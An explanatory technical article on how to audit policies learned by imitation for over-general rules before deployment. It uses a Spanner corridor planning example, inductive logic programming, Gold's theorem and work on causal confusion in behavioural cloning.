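# Auditing imitation-learned policies for over-general rules before deployment

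## What is an over-general rule in a policy learned from demonstrations?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of an expert at work. Engineers use it where good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to program, such as in driving or handling objects with a robot arm. A system may reproduce every recorded action correctly and still act on a rule that fails in situations the recordings never contained. Such a rule is over-general, meaning that it covers more situations than the recordings give evidence for. A pre-deployment audit is a search for such rules.

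A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For a robot arm, it might list the joint angles and the positions of nearby objects; for a planning program, it is a list of the facts that currently hold. Many systems receive only an *observation*, which is a partial view of the state, such as a camera image. A *policy* is a function that picks an action for each state. It is now usually a neural network, and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines what it computes. A *demonstration* is a record of one run by an expert, with each state that came up and the action the expert took there. The expert need not be human; *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) also counts scripted controllers and previously trained policies.

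Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, ignores the order of events. It cuts the demonstrations into M separate pairs of a state s and an action a, and treats them as an ordinary prediction problem: given the state, predict what the expert did. Training adjusts the weights θ so as to make the average error small,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j, \theta)\big)$$

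where f is the network's output and ℓ is the error on a single pair. If the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, ℓ is typically the squared distance between the predicted action and the expert's. If the network chooses among a fixed list of actions, ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's choice, which is zero when the network is certain of the right action and grows without limit as that probability falls. No term in this sum records whether the task succeeded, and no term concerns a state outside the M pairs. What the network computes in other states is a by-product of its architecture and of the course of its training.

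### In what sense a network follows a rule

A trained network can *conform to* a rule even though it has no list of rules to look up. In the sense that *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) takes from the philosophy of mind, a network conforms to a rule if its behaviour on each input matches what the rule describes, whether or not anything inside the network represents the rule. A network can therefore conform to more than one rule at once. In the paper's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may conform both to "pointy ears, therefore cat" and to "slitted pupils, therefore cat", since both describe what it does.

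An auditor can mostly ignore whether a policy follows a rule or merely fits one, because harm comes from actions. If a policy takes the actions a rule calls for throughout some region of states, whatever goes wrong under the rule there also goes wrong under the policy. Philosophers have long argued over the distinction. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a man who is silent in a cemetery, who may be showing reverence or may have a sore throat, and holds that there is still no objective way to settle such cases. But what it means for a network to fit a rule can be defined precisely. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from a set of inputs and a set of outputs, and treats whether a rule stated in terms of them holds of a given network as a yes-or-no decision problem.

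A rule pairs a condition on the state with an action, and it *covers* a state when the condition holds there. An over-general rule gives the right action in the demonstrated states it covers, but it also covers other states where that action is wrong.

### The Spanner corridor

A small planning problem shows the fault in isolation. Spanner is a standard benchmark in automated planning. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a worker starts in a shed at one end of a corridor and has to tighten loose nuts at a gate at the other end. The worker can move only in the direction of the gate. Spanners lie along the route, and each can tighten only one nut. An *instance* is one concrete problem of this family, with its own objects, starting state and goal. The paper's instance has two spanners, two nuts, and two locations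 between the shed and the gate.

A correct policy is short. *PG3* (2022) reports one that was learned by a program and written out as explicit rules. The worker tightens a nut whenever there is a loose one here and a spanner in hand, picks up any spanner that lies here, and otherwise walks to where the loose nuts are. The rules mention no quantities, so they apply to a corridor of any length with any number of spanners. Such a policy succeeds because none of the moves it allows adds to the number of missed spanners, meaning those left behind for good. *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (2021) argues on this ground that a similar policy is correct.

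Suppose the expert follows these rules and every demonstration has two spanners and two nuts. Suppose also that the cloned policy differs from the expert in one rule: on the way to the gate, the worker walks on if there is no spanner at his location *or if he already carries two*. The table shows his states in a two-spanner corridor, then one state from a corridor with three spanners and three nuts.

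| Corridor | Worker's position | Usable spanners carried | Spanner lying here | Expert | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 spanners, 2 nuts | shed | 0 | no | walk on | walk on |
| 2 spanners, 2 nuts | location 1 | 0 | yes | pick up | pick up |
| 2 spanners, 2 nuts | location 1 | 1 | no | walk on | walk on |
| 2 spanners, 2 nuts | location 2 | 1 | yes | pick up | pick up |
| 2 spanners, 2 nuts | location 2 | 2 | no | walk on | walk on |
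| 2 spanners, 2 nuts | gate | 2 | no | tighten | tighten |
| 2 spanners, 2 nuts | gate | 1 | no | tighten | tighten |
| 3 spanners, 3 nuts | location 3 | 2 | yes | pick up | **walk on** |

In the demonstrated corridors, the extra clause never makes a difference. Once the worker holds two spanners, there are none left to find, so "no spanner lies here" is already true. This holds for any corridor with two spanners, whatever its length and wherever they lie. With three spanners, the worker can hold two while the third lies where he is standing. If he leaves it and walks to the gate, he reaches a *dead end*. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) defines this as a reachable state from which no course of action leads to the goal. He can tighten only two of the three nuts, and he can't go back for the last spanner. A concrete run like this, in which a policy violates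 what its users require of it, is a *counterexample*.

On the way to the gate, the expert walks on only when no spanner is lying at the worker's location. The learned policy also walks on whenever the worker carries at least two spanners. The two policies therefore disagree only when the worker has two or more spanners in hand and another is on the floor, a situation that no demonstration includes. Walking on is a mistake there only if the worker carries fewer spanners than there are loose nuts. If the corridor has three spanners but only two nuts, for example, leaving the last spanner on the floor is harmless and saves a step.

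Whether a rule is over-general depends on the instances in which the policy has to work, so someone has to specify them. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) describes a Spanner program that solves every task the benchmark's generator produces, so it has no fault as a solution to the benchmark. It would fail in a workshop where some of the nuts were away from the gate, or where the links ran both ways and the worker had to leave the direct path. For the corridor used here, the family of instances consists of one-way paths with all nuts at the gate, any number of nuts, and at least as many spanners as nuts.

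The faulty rule is invented for illustration, but learned policies have failed on Spanner in a similar way. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained networks on corridors with at most four nuts and six spanners and tested them with up to 12 nuts and 24 spanners. Two versions of their training method solved 18 and 15 of the 22 test instances, and the failures were on instances with more nuts or spanners than any in training. They suspected that training had visited too few dead ends. A variant that computed exact values for all states, including dead ends, then solved every test instance. This evidence is only suggestive, because the networks learned by trial and error rather than by imitation, and nobody worked out what rule they conformed to.

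A later result suggests where a "two is enough" rule might come from. The best policy in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) solved all 90 Spanner instances of a harder test set (the average over five training runs was 97%), but training on this problem was unstable. The paper hypothesizes that picking up every spanner in sight wastes steps but works at any size, and that pressure towards the shortest plan removes this habit. If that is right, an efficient expert would be a worse teacher than a wasteful one, because the efficient expert would leave spare spanners behind once he had enough. If there were always two nuts, his demonstrations would fit both "pick up enough spanners" and "pick up two".

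### Other failures that look similar

A policy can also fail in a new situation because a rule is *over-specific* and doesn't apply where it should, which calls for a different remedy. If the worker tightened nuts only while at most two were loose, he would stand at the gate with three good spanners and do nothing useful. Bonet and Geffner prove that a policy solves an instance exactly when it is closed (it always has a move while the goal is unreached but still reachable), safe (it never enters a dead end) and acyclic (it never loops forever). The over-specific rule stops the policy from being closed, while the over-general corridor rule makes it unsafe.

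An over-general rule can also cause an endless loop rather than a dead end. Bonet and Geffner give a policy for uncovering a particular block in a pile, in which a gripper lifts a block from above the target and puts it down somewhere that is not above the target. If the rule let the gripper put the block down anywhere, it might lift and replace the same block forever, and an auditor who looked only for dead ends would miss this.

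*Compounding error* is the best-known problem with behavioural cloning. Small mistakes lead the system into states unlike those in the demonstrations, where it makes larger ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. In the corridor, by contrast, the worker does exactly what the expert would have done until he reaches the third spanner, and his first departure from the expert is the fatal one. The standard remedy for compounding error is to have the expert label the states that the learner itself visits. If the learner practised only in two-spanner corridors, the expert would find nothing to correct.

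*Plain inability* is another distinct problem, in which the network cannot compute what the task requires. On a parcel-delivery problem, Ståhlberg and colleagues found that their type of network could not determine whether a vehicle carrying a package was in the package's destination city. Adding that fact to the state fixed the problem, and more training would not have helped. Spanner is not a case of plain inability, because the same type of network can in principle recognise the dead ends.

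### Why held-out demonstrations pass the rule, and what an auditor has to work with

The usual check on a trained model is to measure its average error on held-out data. For the corridor policy that error is zero, however many demonstrations are held out. They come from the same source as the training data, so they also have two spanners, and the policy agrees with the expert in every state that a two-spanner demonstration can contain. As one would expect from learning theory, more data of the same kind adds no evidence about whether the policy's rule is over-general.

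In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained policies for simulated control tasks and video games to near-zero error on held-out expert data, but some of them did badly once they were in control. Their introductory example is a cloned driver that brakes only when the dashboard's brake light is on. *Physical AI* therefore recommends testing policies on complete runs of the task as well as measuring held-out error. Complete runs are useful, but they would not catch the corridor rule by themselves, because a policy that follows it succeeds every time in a two-spanner corridor. The test instance has to differ from the demonstrations in a way that makes the rule fail, and somebody has to think of that difference or search for it.

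Before deployment, an auditor has ways to find an over-general rule that are scarce afterwards. The auditor can examine the demonstrations and count the objects in them. If every demonstration has two spanners and two nuts, the auditor may suspect that the policy has learned "two" instead of "all of them" or "one for each nut", though the count cannot show that it has. The auditor can test this in a simulator by building a corridor with three of each and watching what the policy does, restarting if it reaches a dead end. With access to the weights, the auditor can also study the function directly and try to establish what it does throughout B \ A, whereas a run samples only one state at a time.

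The expert, if still available, can say what to do with two spanners in hand and another on the floor. de Haan and colleagues use both expert queries and runs in the environment to learn which cues a policy should rely on. They note that the expert is sometimes unavailable, since one cannot put a human driver in dangerous situations to see how they react. Santana makes a similar point about training methods that need the expert continually on hand. Auditors vary widely in what they can use. A developer may have the expert, a simulator, the weights and the training data, while the buyer of a closed product may have a simulator but no access to the weights or training data.

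## Why do the demonstrations fail to rule it out?

The demonstrations in the Spanner corridor fit the expert's rule and the faulty one equally well. Inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples, has exact terms for what such a record excludes and what it leaves open. Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe a learning problem by three sets. The background knowledge B contains known facts and relations. The positive examples E⁺ are statements that the learned rules have to imply, and the negative examples E⁻ are statements that they must not imply. The learner searches for a hypothesis H, which is a set of rules, such that

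$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-$$

The sign ⊨ means that if everything on its left is true, the statement on its right is also true ("entails"). A hypothesis is *complete* if it satisfies the first condition and *consistent* if it satisfies the second. In one of Cropper and Dumančić's examples, B lists the jobs of four people and which of them enjoy Lego. Alice is happy, while Bob, Claire and Dave are not. The rule "Lego builders are happy" is complete but inconsistent, because Bob is also a Lego builder. The rule "Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy" is both complete and consistent. Without the negative examples, the definition would give no reason to prefer the second rule.

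For the corridor, let the statement to learn be walk(s), meaning that walking on is right in state s, and consider only states on the way to the gate. B records whether the floor at the worker's location is clear of spanners and how many usable spanners he carries. The expert's rule is then

`walk(S) :- clear(S).`

The conclusion comes first, the sign `:-` stands for "if", and the capital S is a variable that can stand for any state.

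### Broader and narrower rules

One hypothesis is more general than another if it entails everything that the other entails. No algorithm can decide this in every case, so most ILP systems use a more mechanical test, *theta-subsumption*, which Gordon Plotkin introduced around 1970. The test treats a rule, or clause, as a set of literals: its conclusion, together with the negation of each of its conditions. Clause C subsumes clause D if some substitution θ, which replaces variables in C by other terms, makes the literals of C a subset of those of D:

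$$C\theta \subseteq D$$

The expert's rule, for example, subsumes `walk(s5) :- clear(s5), carries(s5,2)`, which describes one recorded step. Replacing S with s5 turns both of the rule's literals into literals of the longer clause. Subsumption implies entailment, but Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) point out in *Inductive Logic Programming* that the converse fails for some clauses that refer to themselves.

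A rule therefore becomes broader if a learner drops a condition or replaces a particular object by a variable. A hypothesis also becomes broader if the learner adds another clause to it. Here are three hypotheses in order, from the most specific to the most general:

- narrow: `walk(S) :- clear(S), carries(S,K), K ≤ 2.`
- expert's: `walk(S) :- clear(S).`
- broad: the expert's clause, plus `walk(S) :- carries(S,K), K ≥ 2.`

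The broad hypothesis is the cloned policy's faulty rule. The table shows where each hypothesis calls for walking on; a dash means it does not.

| Spanners carried | Spanner lying here | In the demonstrations | Narrow | Expert's | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | no | yes | walk on | walk on | walk on |
| 0 or 1 | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| 2 | yes | no | – | – | **walk on** |
| 3 | no | no | **–** | walk on | walk on |

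Plotkin also showed how to generalise from examples as cautiously as possible. The *least general generalisation* of two clauses is the most specific single clause that is more general than both. To compute it, one pairs up the literals that use the same relation, keeps whatever the two have in common, and puts a variable where they differ, always using the same variable for the same pair of terms. Take two of the expert's steps:

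`walk(s1) :- clear(s1), carries(s1,0).`
`walk(s5) :- clear(s5), carries(s5,2).`

The least general generalisation of the two steps is `walk(S) :- clear(S), carries(S,K)`. The worker always carries some number of spanners, even if it is zero, so the last condition is always true and the rule is equivalent to the expert's. If B also lists the fact `at_most_two(s)` for each state where it holds, the generalisation keeps that condition because both steps satisfy it, and the result is the narrow rule. The rule learned from the same two steps therefore depends on the vocabulary used to describe them.

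### What a demonstration says about the other actions

A recorded step is a positive example of the action the expert took. Whether it is also a negative example of the other actions depends on the task. When the expert picks up a spanner in a corridor with two spanners and two nuts, walking on would lead to a dead end, so the step shows that walking on is wrong there. Such steps are enough to exclude the rule "always walk on". At the gate, however, the expert must start with one of two nuts, and either would work. A learner that counted the other nut as a mistake would learn a preference that the task does not require.

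Behavioural cloning does not distinguish between these situations. If a network chooses from a fixed list of actions, their probabilities sum to one, so training that raises the probability of the expert's action lowers that of the others, whether they are right or wrong. But training does this only for recorded states, and none of them shows the worker holding two spanners with a third on the floor. The demonstrations therefore lack the one negative example that would exclude the broad rule.

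Demonstrations from a different instance could supply the missing evidence. *Generalized Planning with Positive and Negative Examples* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2020) describes a robot that has to paint every odd-numbered cell of a corridor. Three plans work in a two-cell corridor. Each has the robot paint a cell and move two steps, but one does this exactly once, another any number of times including zero, and the third at least once. A six-cell corridor rules out the first plan because it has more than one cell to paint. To rule out the plan that allows zero repetitions, the paper adds a negative example, meaning an instance that the plan must *not* solve. In this instance, a one-cell corridor, the robot starts at its goal and has nothing to paint, so the unwanted plan solves it by doing nothing.

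The faulty Spanner rule resembles "once" in this example. A larger instance that the policy should solve is enough to expose it, because in a corridor with three spanners and three nuts, an expert has to pass through the missing state and pick up the last spanner.

### Gold's theorem on learning from positive examples

A 1967 result by E. Mark Gold seems to make learning without negative examples hopeless. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the proof and corrects several misreadings. Gold treated languages as sets of sentences, but his argument works for any sets of cases. A learner receives members of a target set one at a time. Every member eventually appears, and the learner is never told about non-members. It guesses a set after each example, and it succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the right one. To learn a *class* of sets, it has to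 succeed for every set in the class, whatever the order of the examples.

Gold's theorem implies that no learner can learn a class that contains an endless chain of growing sets, L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ and so on, together with their union L∞, if it is shown only positive examples. Rules for picking up spanners form such a class when the learner is shown only pick-ups, with Lₙ as "pick up a spanner if you carry fewer than n" and L∞ as "pick up any spanner". An adversary presents cases from L₁ until the learner settles on L₁, then adds cases from L₂ until it settles on L₂, and so on. If the learner changes its guess forever, the target was L∞ and it never settled. If it settles on L∞, the adversary presents only cases from the current Lₙ from then on, so the target is Lₙ and the guess is wrong. If it stays with some Lₙ, the adversary continues with cases from the next set, and the guess is also wrong.

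The theorem is narrower than people often assume, because it depends on the infinite chain. If no corridor ever holds more than 100 spanners, the chain ends, and a learner that always guesses the smallest set containing everything it has seen so far will reach the right one. A similar strategy works for any finite class. The theorem also does not make any single rule unlearnable, since a learner that always guesses L∞ is right whenever L∞ is the target. Johnson stresses that the theorem applies to every learner, whatever its memory or its preferences among guesses. A preference alone therefore cannot make the whole class learnable, although restricting which sets are candidates can produce a class that is.

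Gold's learner also has an advantage over the cloned policy because it eventually sees every case in the target set. In two-spanner corridors, nobody ever picks up a spanner while already holding two, so the demonstrations could not distinguish L₂ from L₃ even if these were the only candidates. This problem is more basic than the one in Gold's theorem, and restricting the candidates to finitely many rules does not solve it.

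### Choosing a rule without negative examples

Some rule learners search for the missing negative examples. Others choose among the rules that fit the examples by a general principle, such as taking the most specific. *Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Heap Predicates* (2025) describes a learner that does this from positive examples alone. Within set limits on size and form, it returns the most specific hypotheses that cover all the examples.

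In the corridor, the most specific rules might be to walk on only when the floor is clear and the worker has at most two spanners, and to pick up a spanner only when he has fewer than two. At the third spanner neither rule applies, so a program that followed them would stop. That is a failure, but a person can step in and the last spanner is still within reach. An ordinary neural policy doesn't stop in this way, because it computes an action for every input.

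Another principle is to take the simplest rule that fits. *Relational Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, adopts this as the aim of inductive logic programming (ILP) and shows how much the principle depends on negative examples. One of the simplest hypotheses is that the statement to learn is always true. This hypothesis covers every positive example, so only a negative example can exclude it. In the textbook's example, a learner working out which holiday resorts a man called Joe likes starts from the hypothesis that he likes everything.

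The Spanner demonstrations do contain some negative examples, and here the simplest rule is the right one. The expert's rule has a single condition, while the narrow rule has more and the broad rule needs a second clause. If an efficient expert left spare spanners behind and every corridor had two nuts, the simplest rule would be wrong, because "stop collecting at two" is shorter than "stop at one for each nut", which requires comparing two counts.

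Cropper and Dumančić report an objection by Pedro Domingos that applies here. He cites proofs and experiments against the claim, which most ILP systems rely on, that the simpler of two hypotheses with the same *training* error will probably do better on new cases. Taken literally, that claim is false. It is still reasonable to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses for its own sake if they do equally well on new cases.

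A learner can also create negative examples by making the *closed world assumption*, which treats whatever the record does not show as false. According to Muggleton and De Raedt, most applications of standard ILP in the early 1990s used it. In their example, Tweety and Oliver are birds, and the only positive example is that Tweety flies. The assumption makes "Oliver flies" a negative example, which excludes the rule that all birds fly. This is sensible if the record is complete, as a staff list might be, but demonstrations are not complete. If a learner applied the assumption to every state and action, it would forbid both walking past the third spanner and picking it up.

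### Weighing the size of a rule

Bayesian learning offers a compromise between short rules and narrow ones. Muggleton (1996), in *Learning from Positive Data*, scores each hypothesis H that covers all m examples E by its probability given those examples:

$$\ln p(H \mid E) = m \ln\frac{1}{g(H)} - sz(H) + d_m$$

Here g(H) is the generality of the hypothesis, the probability that a randomly drawn case falls under it. The size sz(H) is the negative logarithm of H's probability before any examples, so hypotheses that were initially less likely, typically the more complicated ones, count as larger. The last term is the same for every hypothesis. As examples accumulate, the first term matters more, and broad hypotheses become less probable relative to narrow ones.

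A few demonstrations can be too little evidence to rule out a broad rule that started out more probable. Suppose one rule covers 20 equally likely cases and another covers 10 of those 20. Five examples arrive, drawn evenly and independently from the 10. Under the narrower rule, each example had a probability of 1/10, so the sequence had a probability of (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Under the broader rule, the sequence had a probability of (1/20)⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million, which is 2⁵ = 32 times lower. If the broader rule started out 100 times more probable because it is much simpler, it is still about three times more probable after these five examples. After seven examples, the factor is 2⁷ = 128, and the narrower rule becomes more probable.

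Muggleton dropped Gold's requirement of exact success and instead bounded the learner's expected error. Under assumptions that include a target covering at most half of all cases, he proved that the expected error after m positive examples is at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m. For a mixture of positive and negative examples, his bound is (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m. With 100 examples, the bounds are 11.5% and 10.7%, so the lack of negative examples raises the bound only slightly.

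Muggleton also tested a program, Progol4.2, on classifying animals, recognising illegal chess positions and learning a small English grammar. On the animal and grammar tasks, it needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy when all of them were positive than when some were negative. On the chess task, it needed more. But he generated the examples at random from rules he already knew, so the data matched the theory's assumption about sampling.

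Demonstrations are not a random sample of the states a policy could face. The states in one run follow from one another, so ten steps are not ten independent draws. A skilled expert rarely enters the awkward states that a less skilled one would have to recover from. People also choose which tasks to record based on cost, safety and available equipment. A case can therefore be absent for reasons unrelated to the expert's rule.

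In the corridor, the size argument would support the faulty rule. Suppose the worker is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three spanners in hand when he comes to another. "Pick up any spanner" covers all four cases, while "pick up a spanner if you carry fewer than two" covers only two. Ten demonstrations contain 20 pick-ups, so the formula would favour the narrower, faulty rule by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. This figure is meaningless, since the other two cases are missing only because somebody set up corridors with two spanners.

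If the choice of corridors had nothing to do with the expert's rule, the two rules should be compared by how well each predicts his action *given* the state. Both predict it perfectly, so the likelihood ratio is one to one. Behavioural cloning makes the same comparison, since its loss depends on the probability of the action in each recorded state, not on the probability of the state itself. It therefore avoids the error of the size argument, but under this comparison the data favour neither rule.

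### What is known about the preferences of neural networks

Training still produces one network, so something other than the data determines which one. Much of the evidence points to a preference for simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn functions from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. They estimated how often a network with random weights computes each function, combined this with how well each function fits the training data, and accurately predicted which functions trained networks would learn. Random networks favoured simple functions strongly enough to offset the far greater number of complicated ones.

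This preference can lead to a shortcut. For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied largely on the digit, the easier cue, rather than the vehicle. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy dropped to about chance.

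Not every network is biased towards simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined networks with random weights and found that the bias depends on common design choices, such as the activation function (the operation each unit applies to its input). With other choices, they could build networks biased towards more complicated functions.

None of these experiments involved policies learned from demonstrations, although work on fine-tuned language models has examined a similar question in larger systems. How simple a rule is also depends on the network and its inputs, much as the least general generalisation depended on the vocabulary in B. "Two" may be easier for a network to compute than "one for each nut" if it receives the number of spanners as an input, and harder if it receives only the difference between spanners and nuts. An auditor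 can use simplicity to list faulty rules the policy is likely to have learned, starting with short ones that fit every demonstration, but has to examine the policy itself to see whether it follows any of them.

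## What happens when a cloned controller relies on the wrong cue?

Some faulty rules depend on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the expert's action in the recordings but isn't the expert's reason for it. One such cue is a trace of the expert's previous action. Experts often repeat an action for many moments in a row, so the last action predicts the next one well. When a clone fails because it relies on such a cue instead of the expert's reason, de Haan and colleagues call the problem *causal misidentification*, though it is better known as causal confusion, after the title of their paper.

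### The brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" compares two cloned drivers with the same architecture, trained on the same drives. Model A receives an image of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only Model B drives well on the road. Model A brakes only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

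Such a bad rule can still fit the recorded data well. Suppose a driver brakes ten times, for 40 frames each, in a 1,000-frame recording, and the light in each frame shows whether he was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after it, when the light is still on. That is 20 errors, so the rule is right in 98% of the frames. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

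### Why an intervention separates a cause from a correlate

De Haan and colleagues draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, in which the state at time t consists of variables X₁ to Xₙ. Some of these variables, such as the position of a pedestrian, have an arrow to the expert's present action. Those without one are *nuisance variables*. The previous state and action influence all the present variables. For example, the driver's earlier braking turns on the light, and the earlier scene largely determines where the pedestrian is now and therefore whether the driver brakes. The light is thus correlated with the driver's present braking, even though it has no effect on the driver. The previous state and action are *confounders*, meaning common causes of both.

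An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable by hand and so removes every arrow that leads into it. In the invented recording, the driver is braking in 390 of the 400 frames with the light on, but in only 10 of the 600 frames with the light off. Now suppose a mechanic rewires the light so that it goes on and off at random. The driver ignores it and brakes 40% of the time in either case:

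$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.975 \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.4$$

Behavioural cloning estimates how likely the expert is to brake when the brake indicator light is on. Once the clone is driving, it matters more how the expert would respond if something other than the expert's braking had set the light. The clone's own actions now determine the light, so the old correlation with the expert's braking may no longer hold. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner can predict the expert's response to every intervention only if it has the right causal graph.

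A standard method for finding the causal graph from recordings tests whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. The researchers tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley, after adding the previous action to the input as a nuisance variable. The previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Once the previous state and action were known, all three fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them was a cause. The method fails here because the previous state and action fully determine the present state, so even a true cause adds no information.

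### Experiments with the previous action as an input

de Haan and colleagues tested cloning on MountainCar, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and on the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were policies that the researchers had trained by trial and error. In the confounded condition, the clone also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the original condition, random noise took the place of the extra number, and the game images had no symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

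All the clones reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. With more demonstrations, the clones in the original condition approached the expert's reward, while those in the confounded condition needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded clone had lower held-out error than the original clone but scored worse when it played.

The paper also reproduces results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving policies on the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both policies received overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts held-out expert behaviour, so lower is better.

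| Input | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but covered little more than half the distance of the policy without it. It also did worse on the other two measures, although the ranges overlap. This is weaker evidence of causal confusion than the experiments with an added action, because a car's history also contains useful information and makes the input larger. In MountainCar and Hopper, the noise kept the number of inputs equal, so input size cannot explain the difference there.

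### One network for every mask

If the developers knew which variables were nuisances, they could hide them from the network, as in model B. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which ones to hide. Training a separate policy for each choice would take too long, so de Haan and colleagues train a single network that works with all of them. A *mask* G is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each visible variable. For every training example, the program draws a mask at random, multiplies each variable by its entry in the mask, and gives the network the result together with the mask:

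$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network needs G as an input because a hidden variable would otherwise look the same as one whose value is zero. After training, one set of weights contains a policy for every mask. Some of these policies depend on the brake light, and others have to use the pedestrian.

The second stage chooses a mask using new evidence, which can come from trial runs or from the expert. With trial runs, the program picks a mask, runs the corresponding policy for one episode, and records the total reward. It then fits a formula in which each visible variable adds a fixed amount to the predicted reward, and in later episodes it picks masks with high predictions more often. The formula makes the search manageable because the program has to estimate only one number per variable, even though 30 variables allow more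 than a billion masks. After the last episode, the program returns the mask with the highest prediction.

To query the expert, the program first collects states by running a mixture of the policies. It selects the states where policies with different masks disagree most, such as one with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off, and asks the expert what to do in them. It then favours masks whose policies match the expert's answers.

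On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs and expert queries both led to the correct mask, and trial runs recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. DAgger, the standard remedy for compounding error, needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the Atari games, trial runs improved all three policies and closed the gap completely on Pong and UpNDown, but expert queries did not work. The researchers suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

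"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also tested GAIL, an imitation method in which the learner practises until its runs resemble the expert's. Adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to GAIL's performance on Hopper, which suggests that causal confusion is a weakness of cloning from fixed recordings more than of imitation in general. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

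The mask method assumes that the variables are *disentangled*, meaning that each describes a separate aspect of the scene. If a nuisance and a true cause share a variable, hiding one also hides the other. Pixels are not disentangled, so for the games the researchers trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, in a way that encourages each number to describe something different. To test the assumption, they mixed the MountainCar variables by a fixed rotation, so that each number combined several of the original variables. The reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 trial runs, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries.

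### Changing the starting state

Trial runs require a score for each run, and queries require an expert who can answer them. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither scores nor an expert to query, but it does require control over where each demonstration begins.

The developers start the system in random states across the full range of possibilities and record what the expert does from each. For each observed variable, the program checks whether any part of the starting state is statistically related both to that variable and to one of the expert's next few actions. If not, it hides the variable. For example, the initial colour of an indicator light is unrelated to the pedestrian's position, so the program hides the light. The test uses the starting state because later in a run almost everything is correlated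 through a shared past. Choosing that state at random also removes the influence of whatever would normally have produced it.

The researchers prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost surely never hides a variable that influences the expert. It may still leave some nuisance variables visible. The proof assumes that the expert's way of responding stays the same over time, and that he uses only information derived from the true state and reacts within a known number of steps.

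Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with an added trace of the previous action. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, the trace was a square that changed colour. In Reacher, where it moves a two-jointed arm to a target, the trace was a dot that changed position. The method beat ordinary cloning on both tasks. On CartPole it came close to a policy trained on images from which a person had removed the trace, but on Reacher a gap remained. They attribute this gap to imperfect disentanglement, so the method has the same weakness as the earlier one. Starting states that cover the whole range include dangerous ones, so the method is easier to use in a simulator than on a road.

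### Comparing several environments

Sometimes developers have only recordings. If these come from different environments, a true cause of the expert's actions should predict those actions the same way in each, while a nuisance may not. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) turns this idea into a training method. A network divides each observation into a part common to all environments and a part specific to one, and the policy may use only the common part. One term in the training loss penalises the network if another network can tell from the common part which environment the observation came from. Other terms keep the two parts independent, make them jointly sufficient to predict the next observation, and discourage actions that lead to states unlike the expert's.

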